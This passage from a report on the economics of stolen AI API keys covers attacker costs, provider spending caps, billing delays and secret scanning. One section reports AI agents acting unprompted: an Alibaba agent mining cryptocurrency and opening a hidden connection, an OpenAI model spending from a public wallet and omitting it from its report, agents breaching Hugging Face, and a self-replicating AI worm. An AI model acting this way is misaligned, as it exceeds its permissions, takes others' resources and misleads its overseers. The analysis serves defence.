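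The attacker would save less in practice, because stolen access isn't free. In the earlier example, buying and operating a credential costs $100, more than the $80 of inference for a single intrusion. Theft makes more sense for someone who plans many intrusions or has already found a key inside a victim's network.

Most of the saving comes from using AI, even at full price. In the AISI test, a model did about six hours of expert work for $80 of inference. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $300, so a paying attacker saves $220, and stealing access saves at most another $80. Anthropic argues that AI now lets individuals run campaigns that once needed teams. Its cases support this, but they give little evidence of how many of those campaigns depended on stolen keys.

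The price of inference hardly matters to an extortionist. GTG-50020 had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. Even if victims paid only one demand in a hundred, a $1.5 million demand would bring in $15,000 on average, and a criminal who expects that much will readily pay $400 for inference.

Stolen inference matters more to an attacker who tries thousands of targets and gains little from each. Suppose each attempt uses $10 of inference, one in 500 succeeds and each success brings in $2,000. Trying 10,000 targets at list price costs $100,000 and brings in $40,000. If each stolen credential supplies $4,000 of inference and costs $100 to buy and operate, the attacker needs 25 of them, for $2,500, which leaves $37,500 to cover all other expenses. Anthropic expects AI to make such marginal targets worth attacking because it lowers the cost of each attempt.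 Stolen inference would lower that cost further, provided that each success doesn't take much human time.

An attacker with free inference can also let an agent try for longer, but the benefit of each extra token shrinks quickly. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, spending $100 per attempt instead of $10 adds about 17 points. An attacker who pays list price would spend the extra $90 whenever a success is worth more than about $530, so theft makes the longer attempts worthwhile mainly against targets worth less than that.

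These costs also give a rough threshold for the loop. If a stolen key supplies $2,000 of usable inference and each attempt costs $80, R exceeds 1 when more than one target in 25 yields a working AI key. At $400 an attempt, the threshold rises to one in five. The hacktivist got inside a third of the 42 targets. An attacker with the same success rate would need to find a working AI key in about one in eight intrusions at $80 an attempt, or three in five at $400. One in eight is plausible for companies that build software with AI, but three in five would be difficult almost anywhere else.

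Random personal computers are much poorer targets. Okta found one working AI key for every 245 infected machines. At $2,000 a key, the loop would be profitable only if the attacker spent less than about $8 on inference per infection, and infostealers can steal the keys without using any inference.

An attack also uses stolen access far more slowly than a relay does. Running Opus 4.6 in the AISI test cost about $8 an hour. At that rate, one agent running continuously for three weeks would use about $4,000 of access. The thieves who took METR's key used about 150 times as much, which suggests they were reselling access or running a very large number of agents. METR doesn't say what they used it for. Its staff were slow to notice because their own tests use enormous numbers of tokens. An owner with a much smaller bill could just as easily miss an extra $8 an hour.

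### The value of someone else's name

A stolen key also hides who is using the model. Anthropic lists this concealment as one of three things criminals gain from stolen AI credentials, along with compute and something to sell. The hacktivist spread requests over several stolen keys so that they blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes attackers harvesting AI keys in bulk from exposed settings files. It notes that this gives them access without registration and, like a relay's pool of keys, some protection against revocation.

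The cover that stolen access provides could be worth more to an attacker than the inference. Imagine an attacker who plans ten intrusions, each using $80 of inference, and would pay $200,000 to avoid arrest. If using a traceable paid account raises the chance of arrest by one percentage point, avoiding that account is worth $2,000, compared with $800 for the inference. Nobody has measured the added risk or what criminals would pay to avoid arrest. With the other figures unchanged, the inference would be worth more only if the added risk were below 0.4 percentage points.

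This comparison overstates the advantage of stolen keys, though, because few criminals would open an account in their own name. They could use a false identity, a relay or an open-weight model instead. A stolen key helps only as far as it improves on the best of those options, which could be very little for someone who already has a safe way to reach a model.

Using a stolen key makes it harder for investigators to find the attacker's name and address, and a ban on the account affects the key's owner instead of the attacker. But a provider that keeps or scans prompts can still see what the attacker is doing. Anthropic worked out that the hacktivist spoke French, which organisations they attacked and how they did it, even though every request went through someone else's key.

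Attackers with plenty of money may use stolen keys partly to avoid being identified. A group that demands $1.5 million doesn't need to save $80, but it may not want a payment record with an AI company.

### What agents have done unprompted

In all the cases so far, a person decided to steal the access and chose what to use it for. Anthropic found that even in the most automated operations, people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The unattended agent in the example would have to do all of this itself. There is some evidence that agents take computing power or money without being told to, but for small and temporary purposes.

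The best-known case comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained ROME, a programming agent, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the agent's logs showed that it had been running code at the times of the alerts.

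None of the tasks included a request for mining or required it. The agent had diverted GPUs meant for its training, and in one instance it also opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. The problem recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The researchers traced the traffic to particular actions, which is good evidence that an agent can misuse computing power unprompted but much weaker evidence that ROME wanted money. *Let It Flow* doesn't say whose wallet the coins would have gone to, how much the agent mined or whether it tried to spend anything. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of training. An agent that learns by trying many commands might start a mining program without any plan for the proceeds.

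In a more recent case, an agent did spend something that belonged to someone else. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on a test network. The model needed test tokens, a kind of play money, to pay the network's fees. When it couldn't get any for free, it checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (passwords made of ordinary words) were public, found one with enough tokens and used it.

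The model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. This happened in June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later.

The agent used a trivial amount, but its steps resemble those of someone who tests leaked keys. It lacked a resource, searched for credentials that would provide it, found a working one and used it without the owner's consent. Once the app was running, the agent had no reason to continue.

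Grigera Naón also mentions a more serious incident in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used exposed login credentials and security flaws to run code on the company's servers. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, however, and nothing in the account suggests that they used the servers to keep themselves running.

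### Could an agent pay its own way?

AISI tested the necessary skills separately in *RepliBench*, which measures whether an agent can obtain money or computing, get hold of its own weights (the files that make up a model), copy itself to other machines and keep running there. In 2025, AISI tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found that they succeeded at many of the component skills but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The network tests show that models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is no longer very reassuring.

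*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could support itself. It would take payments in its own cryptocurrency wallet, pay for inference, computing and fees, and keep a reserve for bad periods. Once it had saved enough, it would rent more computing and start a copy. The stolen-key loop has the same condition, except that this agent can earn its income honestly. The paper argues that existing technology makes such an agent feasible, but it doesn't measure whether one could earn enough.

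The agent wouldn't need much money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) estimates that renting hardware for a capable open-weight model costs $1 to $8 an hour, depending on the model's size, or $24 to $192 a day. Mining on one stolen machine wouldn't cover the rent on another like it. If mining returns about 2% of the price of the computing, as in the earlier cloud cases, the agent would need about 50 stolen machines to rent one of the same kind. GPUs might return more than the ordinary processors in those cases, but even at 10% the agent would need ten stolen machines for each one it rented. An agent that controlled 50 machines could run on one of them instead of renting.

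In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a computer worm they built, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over and uses them to plan an attack on each new target. Because it doesn't need an AI company's service, no company can stop it by cancelling an access key or capping a bill.

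Researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 experiments, each lasting a week. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public after the model's training cutoff.

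Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. That is true of the inference bill, but someone still has to build the worm, and it can keep spreading only if it finds enough machines with chips that can run the model. For this worm, the loop's R is the computing it gains from new machines divided by the computing it uses to capture them. R was evidently high enough for the worm to spread on this network, where the researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable.

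People also built and released the worm, so it shows what an agent can do once someone has given it the goal of spreading. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats an agent that decides on its own to spread as a separate threat. It notes that agents have attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests, but that current systems may not have a lasting motive to do so. A self-financing agent would need one, because it would have to keep finding credentials or computers long after it finished any single task.

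## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

Limits that the owner or provider set before a theft partly determine how much an attacker can take from one credential. A cap of a few hundred dollars makes a bought credential unprofitable for most resellers, and new accounts at the main AI providers now start with similar caps. But a customer who has bought as little as $500 of credit from OpenAI can have a monthly limit of $200,000. Most of the tighter controls are also off until the customer turns them on.

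### What each control limits

Providers use the words "limit", "quota" and "budget" loosely, although the controls behind them do different things to the cost model.

| Control | What it does | Effect in the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Restricts requests or tokens per minute | Puts a ceiling on the spending rate s |
| Quota | Restricts total use over a day or month | Sets the cap C for each period |
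| Hard cap | Stops the service when spending reaches a set sum | Sets the cap C |
| Budget alert | Sends a message while spending continues | Shortens the lifetime T only if someone acts on it |

Most caps reset each month. If a thief steals a key with a $500 monthly cap on 25 January and nobody revokes it, the thief can spend $500 by the end of the month and another $500 from 1 February.

A budget alert does not stop spending by itself. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, a guide to controlling spending on Amazon's language model service, warns customers of this and tells them to pair each budget with something that enforces it. In the earlier invented example, an attacker spends $500 an hour, so an alert set at $200 goes out after 24 minutes at the earliest. If the owner is asleep and reads it seven hours later, the attacker has spent another $3,500.

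Rate limits usually count tokens, so the same limit allows much higher spending on an expensive model than on a cheap one. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, input text that the system has recently processed and stored doesn't count towards the limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute could send 10 million if 80% of them came from storage. Anthropic still charges for those tokens, but at a lower rate. Google added rate limits based on spending in June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documents. These limits depend on the account's billing history.

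### The quota behind the $46,000 estimate

The best-known early figure for LLMjacking losses, $46,000 a day, is really a calculation about limits. Sysdig took Amazon's default limit for Claude 2 in 2024, which was 500,000 tokens a minute. (Amazon called this a quota, but it is a rate limit in the sense used here.) At an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, an attacker at the limit would spend $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Amazon applied the limit separately in each region where it ran the model, and Sysdig assumed that the attacker used four regions:

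$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This amount is what a thief could have spent by running at full speed day and night in all four regions, with equal amounts of input and output. No victim had lost that amount. Limiting the account to one region would have lowered the maximum to $11,520. Also cutting the token limit to a tenth would have lowered it to $1,152, and most customers would never have noticed either restriction.

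In September 2024, Sysdig raised its worst-case estimate to over $100,000 a day for an attacker using Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. The busiest burst Sysdig recorded that summer was 61,000 requests in three hours. If each request cost as much as the short story priced in the first section, the burst cost about $450, or $150 an hour, compared with $1,920 an hour in Sysdig's first estimate. The true figure was probably higher, because role-play conversations tend to be longer than that story. By November 2026, Google was reporting real incidents that cost more than $100,000 a day.

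Rate limits have become much looser since 2024. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 40 million tokens a minute for established customers on its leading models, 80 times the limit in Sysdig's estimate. The last column below uses an illustrative average price of $10 per million tokens, not OpenAI's actual price.

| OpenAI tier | Credit bought to qualify | Tokens per minute | Monthly limit | Time for a thief to reach it |
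|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | 1 million | $500 | 50 minutes |
| Launch | $100 | 4 million | $5,000 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Grow | $500 | 40 million | $200,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

On these numbers, a thief can use up a month's allowance within a working day at every tier. The rate limit therefore barely reduces the total loss, although it gives the owner some time to react.

A separate OpenAI rule gives more time to notice a theft. Once an account's traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, it should grow by no more than about 50% every 15 minutes, and OpenAI may refuse requests if it grows faster. A thief who starts at a million tokens a minute and follows this rule spends about $1,200 in the first hour, compared with $24,000 at the full Grow rate. The thief still reaches $200,000 in just over ten hours, less than two hours later than without the rule. OpenAI uses the rule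 to protect its servers from sudden surges, and it limits theft only if someone notices within the first few hours.

### What providers offer in late 2026

Hard caps that customers can set themselves are mostly new. In October 2025, a developer who posts as ea016 warned in *Tell HN*, on the forum Hacker News, that OpenAI had removed its hard budget limits some months earlier and now only sent emails. After that change, the owner of a leaked key on the highest tier could not set a cap below $200,000 a month. Another customer, in *I want to prevent OpenAI from charging more than a fixed amount*, wanted to cap spending at $5 a month but could find only alerts.

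OpenAI again offers a hard spending limit, which customers can turn on for a whole organisation or a single project, according to its *Spend limits*. In March 2026, Google introduced spending caps for projects that use its Gemini models. In July it launched broader caps for Google Cloud, which reached general availability in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

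| Service | Monthly cap the provider sets | Hard cap the customer can set | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 to $200,000 on paid tiers | Organisation or project | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000; none for customers with custom terms | Organisation or workspace, except the default workspace | None stated |
| Google, Gemini API | $250 to $100,000 or more on paid tiers | Project | Up to about 10 minutes |
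| Google Cloud | None for the account as a whole | One service in one project at a time | Not instant, no figure given |
| AWS | None for the account as a whole | Project, for a limited number of customers | None stated |

AWS has been the slowest to offer a cap. It announced a spend limit in September but has released it only to some customers. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published by the consultancy Convective on 4 December 2026, overlooks that limit and tells customers they have to build their own, which is still right for many of those without access. On 1 December, AWS also announced dollar limits for individual users and groups of its language model service. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, writes that administrators can block spending when someone reaches a limit. The company's announcement, PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*,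 describes a stricter check before each request reaches the model, which would leave much less room for overspending.

As of 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud had no general hard cap on spending. It stopped free-trial and similar accounts when they ran out of credit, but pay-as-you-go customers could only set budgets that sent alerts.

Prepayment may protect small customers better than any of these caps. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says that new accounts pay in advance, with a default first purchase of $10. Someone who steals a key to such an account can use that $10 of credit, plus any further usage that goes through before OpenAI cuts it off. The $10 is less than the $15 that eSentire saw sellers ask for a single key.

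OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default, so an account buys more credit whenever its balance runs low. Customers can set an optional monthly limit on these purchases. Without one, a thief's spending triggers new purchases, and OpenAI automatically raises an account's tier as its total purchases grow. A theft could therefore raise a small account's monthly usage limit from $500 to $200,000 after $500 of purchases, unless the card is declined first. Google's *Billing* describes a safer arrangement for the Gemini API. New customers normally prepay, they have to set up automatic reloading themselves, and an account can't reach the highest tier until 30 days after its first payment.

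Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four services on which customers can cap spending, two for AI models and two for running programs on demand. Ordinary rented machines are not among them, so a thief with a cloud credential could still rent them to mine cryptocurrency. A powerful enough cloud credential might also let the thief remove the cap, as Unit 42 has seen attackers do with billing limits. An API key for a model doesn't give that kind of control, so caps are more dependable against stolen keys than against stolen cloud accounts.

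### How much gets past a cap

A provider can enforce a cap only once it knows how much the customer has spent, and billing systems take time to add up charges. If the attacker spends at rate s and the delay is d, the overspend is s × d. The second column uses the rate from the invented example, and the third uses the rate from Google's worst incidents.

| Delay | Overspend at $500 an hour | Overspend at $100,000 a day |
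|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $83 | $694 |
| 1 hour | $500 | $4,167 |
| 8 hours | $4,000 | $33,333 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $100,000 |

Gemini project caps have a delay of about ten minutes. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* (July 2026) describes a home-made control for Amazon's models with a one-hour delay, and a faster version that costs about $12 a month more. Convective says AWS's budget data updates up to three times a day, which is an average gap of eight hours. Google Cloud bases its caps on quicker estimates at list price because its detailed cost reports can take more than 24 hours.

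A delay in enforcing the cap raises the attacker's income from one credential to v × (C + s × d), because spending continues at rate s for time d after it reaches the cap C. In the invented example, a $100 cap with no delay removes the whole gain of an attacker who would otherwise have paid list price. With a ten-minute delay, an attacker spending $500 an hour spends another $83 after reaching the cap, so the owner would have to set the cap at $17 to keep the total at $100.

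At the higher rate, no cap is low enough, because the attacker gets $694 of use in the ten minutes before the provider reacts, even if the cap is zero. Only a rate limit of $600 an hour or less can keep the overspend from exceeding $100. A reseller who earns a tenth of list price would make $69 from the same $694 and still lose money, so the ten-minute delay matters much less when the attacker is reselling access.

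Late billing data can also make a theft look ongoing after it has stopped. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys. Some or all of that may have been earlier use that was billed late. At $10 a minute, a ten-minute delay would allow another $100 in charges.

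### Spreading the use over more credentials

An attacker who reaches a cap can switch to another credential, but each dollar of use then costs more because the attacker has to pay for every new credential. The cost per dollar of use is (a + o) ÷ C, where a + o is again $100 in the invented example.

| Cap per credential | Credentials needed for $4,000 of use | Total cost | Cost per dollar of use |
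|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 | $100 | 2.5 cents |
| $1,000 | 4 | $400 | 10 cents |
| $500 | 8 | $800 | 20 cents |
| $200 | 20 | $2,000 | 50 cents |

Relays charge about 5 to 15 cents per dollar of use at list price, so a reseller with these costs loses money at a $500 cap and roughly breaks even at $1,000. An attacker who would otherwise pay list price still saves half at a $200 cap.

Caps do much less against someone who gathers leaked keys in bulk. If a working key costs $5 to find and operate, then even with a $200 cap, each dollar of model use costs them only 2.5 cents when they use the key up to its limit. A relay can easily make money at that price. Low caps therefore hurt small resellers most and may leave the business to larger ones.

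Large relays would eventually run short of keys, though. If the account behind each of the 181 working OpenAI keys that Demir and colleagues found had a $200 monthly cap, together they would supply $36,200 of use a month. Running up a $1 million bill in a month would take 5,000 such accounts.

Creating more keys on the same account doesn't get round these caps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set their main limits for the whole account or organisation, and Google adds up the use of every key in a project before it applies the project's cap. An attacker who wants more than the cap allows therefore has to find another victim. Sysdig's estimate was so high partly because Amazon's limit applied separately in each region, so a thief could multiply it by moving between regions.

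Most of the money at risk is in a few large accounts. If 99 customers have caps of $500 and one has a cap of $200,000, that one account holds 80% of what a thief could take. Tighter caps on small accounts would make large ones more attractive by comparison, and sellers who know the caps would charge more for the large accounts. Sellers already seem to do this with cloud accounts, since the asking price in IBM's data rises with the credit in the account. But a buyer who pays more for a credential also loses more if it stops working.

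### When the cap stops the owner

A spending cap cuts off the customer as well as the thief. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, service pauses until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit. A thief who used up the allowance on the second of the month could leave the owner without service for four weeks. In practice the owner would probably cancel the stolen key and ask for a higher limit, but would have no service in the meantime. On a prepaid Gemini account, every key in every project stops working when the balance reaches zero.

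AWS's new limit is harsher. It pauses everything in the project, including databases and websites unrelated to the stolen credential. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS recommends the limit mainly for experiments and learning. Customers can't set it below $20 or below AWS's estimate of their likely spending. That estimate includes what the project has already spent that month, so a thief's use may raise the minimum before the owner tries to set a limit.

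Caps also sometimes seem to block customers who are still under them. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complains that Gemini rejected every request for more than 15 hours, with an error saying the project was over its cap. Google's page showed that the project had used ¥9,089 of ¥20,000. This is one customer's account, and the cause could be a fault in the cap or in the figures on the page. Either way, a business that depends on the service would have good reason to hesitate to turn on a cap.

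In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that providers should turn hard caps on by default and let customers opt out. He expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That seems right for individuals and small projects, but for a business it depends on how much an interruption would cost.

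Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $50,000, an expected loss of $500. A cap would prevent most of that loss, but has a 5% chance each year of cutting off the firm's own customers during a busy week. If the cutoff would cost the firm $20,000, the cap's expected cost is $1,000 a year and the firm is better off without it. If the cutoff would cost only $2,000, the expected cost is $100 and the firm is better off with it. In either case, a default cap that is well above normal use and easy to raise would suit the firm better than a choice between a tight cap and none.

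Customers can also limit the damage by dividing their work into projects. A firm that spends $1,000 a month could give an experimental project its own key and a $50 cap. If someone steals that key, the firm loses about $50 and its other projects keep running.

### Who pays, and who has reason to set limits

The customer is usually responsible for the bill at first, including any spending beyond a cap. When Stephen and Babar (2026) announced Google's project caps in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, they said that users pay for any overspend during the ten-minute delay. Google Cloud also bills for overspend as usual.

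OpenAI says it may refund credit that a customer has already used if it confirms that the use was unauthorised. Google refunds prepaid Gemini credit only when the customer switches to postpaid billing, and postpaid customers come under Google Cloud's general refund policy. Prepaying therefore reduces the possible loss but also the chance of recovering it.

These rules affect how hard each side tries to prevent theft. In the earlier invented example, a thief ran up a $4,000 bill for use that cost the provider $1,500 to supply. If the victim pays, the provider has $2,500 left for overheads and profit. If the provider waives the bill, it loses $1,500. A provider that always collected would have little direct financial reason to build better caps. Customers would have little reason to use those caps if the provider always gave refunds.

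Providers also have reasons to act that don't depend on who is legally liable. Some customers can't or won't pay a huge bill, and fear of one drives others away. Willison has heard from many people who won't use AWS for personal projects because a runaway service might bankrupt them. Google's caps for Gemini followed a series of billing complaints, according to PPC Land.

Customers have the least financial reason to limit usage when their credit is free. METR wasn't paying for the tokens used on its stolen key (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*), so the developer that supplied the credit had the stronger financial reason to limit it.

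Liability could also be split at the cap, with the customer paying up to the sum they chose and the provider absorbing the rest. Customers would still have a reason to set a sensible cap and protect their keys. The provider would pay for any overrun during the billing delay, which only it can shorten. At the rate of Google's worst incidents, a ten-minute delay would cost the provider at most $694 per theft at list price, and less at its own costs.

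## Anomaly detection and revocation

Detection and revocation shorten the credential lifetime T. A leaked key goes through exposure, first misuse, detection, a decision on how to respond, and revocation. T is zero if the provider revokes the key before anyone misuses it, which providers can sometimes do when a key appears on GitHub. Once misuse has begun, the documented responses have taken hours to weeks, which is usually long enough for a reseller to make a profit.

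### How soon someone tries a leaked key

Security researchers often leak Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on purpose to see who uses them. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) lists at least nine posts about this from 2020 to 2023 and describes them as a genre of their own.

Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes an August 2023 test in which researchers put cloud keys into copies of public GitHub projects and immediately deleted the keys, leaving them visible only in the projects' history. A cryptojacking operation that Unit 42 calls EleKtra-Leak still found them and began exploring the account within about five minutes. It made more than 400 requests across many regions in seven minutes, so it was clearly automated.

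Clutch Security, which sells software for managing credentials, placed keys on more than a dozen sites, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Entro, a competitor, placed keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that Entro's keys were real but lacked permission to run a model. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a different key in each of 75 private GitHub projects and made the projects public for between one minute and 12 hours. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security compared GitHub with two similar sites, GitLab and Bitbucket, using decoy keys that report each attempt to use them. Permiso leaked a single key and recorded what attackers did with it.

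| Test | Keys | Place | First outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2023 | Not stated | GitHub | About 5 minutes |
| Permiso, 2024 | 1 | GitHub | "Within minutes" |
| Clutch Security, 2024 | Not stated | GitHub, Docker Hub | Minutes |
| | | PyPI, Pastebin, Postman | Several hours |
| | | GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and others | 1 to 5 days |
| Entro | Not stated | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
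| Codatus, 2026 | 75 | GitHub | 6 minutes at the fastest |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | Not stated | GitHub | 43 uses in the first hour |
| | | GitLab | 2 uses in the first hour |
| | | Bitbucket | None in 48 hours |

In every test, it took only minutes for someone to try a key left on GitHub, but the results for almost all other sites differed. Clutch's keys on Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, attracted attackers within minutes, while those on npm, a site for JavaScript packages, attracted none. In an earlier test by a company called Cybenari, the fastest access took under a minute on npm and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, according to ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*. If each test left only a few keys on each site, a single scanner that started or stopped watching a site could explain the difference.

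Truffle Security attributes the gap between GitHub and its competitors to how easily software can track new content. GitHub publishes a live stream of changes, which scanners check every few minutes. Bitbucket offers no way to filter projects by recent activity. A key exposed on Bitbucket is therefore safer for a while, but there are also fewer people looking for it on the owner's behalf.

The first use of an exposed key isn't always theft. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys to GitHub, almost all of the attempts to use them came from one company. Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, but 134 of those uses only checked whether a key worked. The other five came from one machine that looked around the accounts behind two of the keys. A thief may still have been using the checks to keep track of working keys, since one operation made 126 of them and kept retesting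 keys for a day.

The tests may also miss some thieves. Unit 42 believes that EleKtra-Leak kept a list of accounts that often leaked keys and avoided those accounts, probably because they looked like traps. The researchers had to create new accounts automatically to keep attracting attacks.

Replacing keys every hour limits each thief to an hour of use. Clutch Security (2024) nevertheless concluded from its test that regularly replacing keys doesn't work, because attackers compromised keys at the same rate even when its researchers replaced them every hour and leaked the new ones. That rate is the wrong measure of whether replacement works, since anyone who publishes every new key will keep attracting thieves.

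### What providers do when a key appears on GitHub

GitHub's secret scanning searches public code for strings that match known key formats and reports them to the companies that issued the keys. Because it doesn't depend on misuse, it can find a leaked key before a thief uses it.

GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would automatically disable leaked keys that GitHub reported, and that the whole process would take "just a few seconds". Anthropic joined GitHub's reporting program in August 2024 and, according to GitHub (2024), revokes the reported keys and notifies their owners. AWS quarantines a leaked key, which means it restricts what the key can do but leaves cancellation and any further steps to the owner.

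| Provider | Response to an exposed key | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disables it | "Just a few seconds", according to GitHub in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Deactivates it and emails the owner | GitHub's report is immediate; no time given for deactivation |
| Google, for Gemini | Blocks its access to Gemini | "Fast-acting" for new keys, with no figure |
| AWS | Quarantines it and contacts the owner | 2 minutes in one test, 4.5 to 9 hours in another |

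The OpenAI figure comes from an announcement, and an independent test would be useful, but the figure is technically plausible. Truffle Security set up an automatic check that revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after someone published it, faster than any outside scanner in its tests.

The time AWS takes to apply the quarantine has varied widely. In Unit 42's test, it took less than two minutes, and EleKtra-Leak arrived about four minutes later. In the Codatus test, it took 4.5 to 9 hours. The difference may be due to how the keys became public. Unit 42 added its keys to projects that were already public, whereas Codatus made whole private projects public, and GitHub may check those more slowly. Codatus has an interest in the result because it plans to sell a service that warns customers when private projects become public, but it published its counts and timings.

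The slowest quarantine was in Permiso's test. AWS found the leaked key on 25 June 2024, the day Permiso published it, and emailed a warning. But Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* records no quarantine until 1 August, 37 days later.

Google had more work to do, because many of the exposed keys were on web pages. According to *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025 and gave Google a list of 2,863 exposed keys. By 12 December, Google had begun to block exposed keys from using Gemini and had a system for finding more. It evidently missed some, since a developer reported charges of about $82,000 in two days on a stolen Gemini key in February 2026, and Truffle Security describes such thefts as copying a key from a public web page.

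Secret scanning also only finds keys in the places it scans. GitGuardian found that about one in four leaks inside companies came from somewhere other than code, such as chat and collaboration tools. GitHub won't detect a key in an infostealer log or one that an intruder copies from a company's private server. For those, the provider has to notice the misuse itself or wait for the owner to report it.

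Owners often leave leaked secrets active even after being warned. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket in the autumn of 2025 and reported them to their owners and to the companies that issued them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. In 63.7% of cases the developer had made no attempt to fix the leak, and many of those who tried only deleted the key from the current version of the file. AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. This is good evidence that secret scanning works, although the sites' users may differ in how carefully they look after their keys.

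Fast scanning also raises *a* for attackers who collect leaked keys themselves. If finding and testing each key costs 50 cents, a working key costs $1 when half the keys work and $25 when only one in 50 does.

### What a quarantined key can still do

When a user's key leaks, AWS quarantines the user by attaching a list of forbidden actions. In 2024 the list didn't include calls to language models, so the quarantine didn't stop the attackers using Permiso's leaked key. On 5 August, four days after the quarantine, one of them began sending thousands of prompts for a sexual role-play service. AWS blocked the prompts about 35 hours later. By then the attackers had run more than 75,000 prompts, and Permiso's bill for the two days was $3,500, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

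AWS told Krebs that it had quickly identified the exposure and that the researchers had chosen not to act on its warning. This is true, and an owner who cancelled the key on the first day would have lost almost nothing. But the Truffle Security results suggest that many real owners wouldn't have acted either.

On 2 October 2024, the day before Permiso's report came out, AWS added about 29 actions to the list that its key quarantine policy forbids. Five of them concern Amazon's language model service, according to Clark (2024), *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*. Sysdig had described LLMjacking five months earlier. A list of forbidden actions will always lag somewhat behind attackers, because someone has to discover a new abuse before AWS can add it.

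The current list, which AWS (2024) last edited in March 2026, stops the user from calling models, starting machines, creating new users and keys, and reading stored files. AWS deliberately chose not to block existing resources, so if an attacker has already started machines to mine cryptocurrency, they keep running. If those machines cost $100 an hour, an owner who takes two days to respond would owe another $4,800, and the attacker would earn about $96 at the 2% return estimated earlier.

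A late quarantine may also miss access the attacker has gained in the meantime. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. With the delays Codatus measured, the quarantine would have come after they had taken control.

AWS holds back because a customer's whole website may depend on a cloud credential, whereas if OpenAI cancels an API key by mistake, only one feature of the customer's product stops working. Even the quarantine will break software that uses the affected user's key to read files or call a model.

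### The signals of a stolen key

A provider that doesn't know a key has leaked can still notice that someone new is using it. Anomaly detection compares current use of an account with its past use and raises an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount.

A sudden jump in usage is the most obvious signal. The developer with the $82,000 bill normally spent about $180 a month, according to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access*. Over the two days, spending averaged almost 7,000 times its usual rate, fast enough to reach a normal month's total in a little over six minutes.

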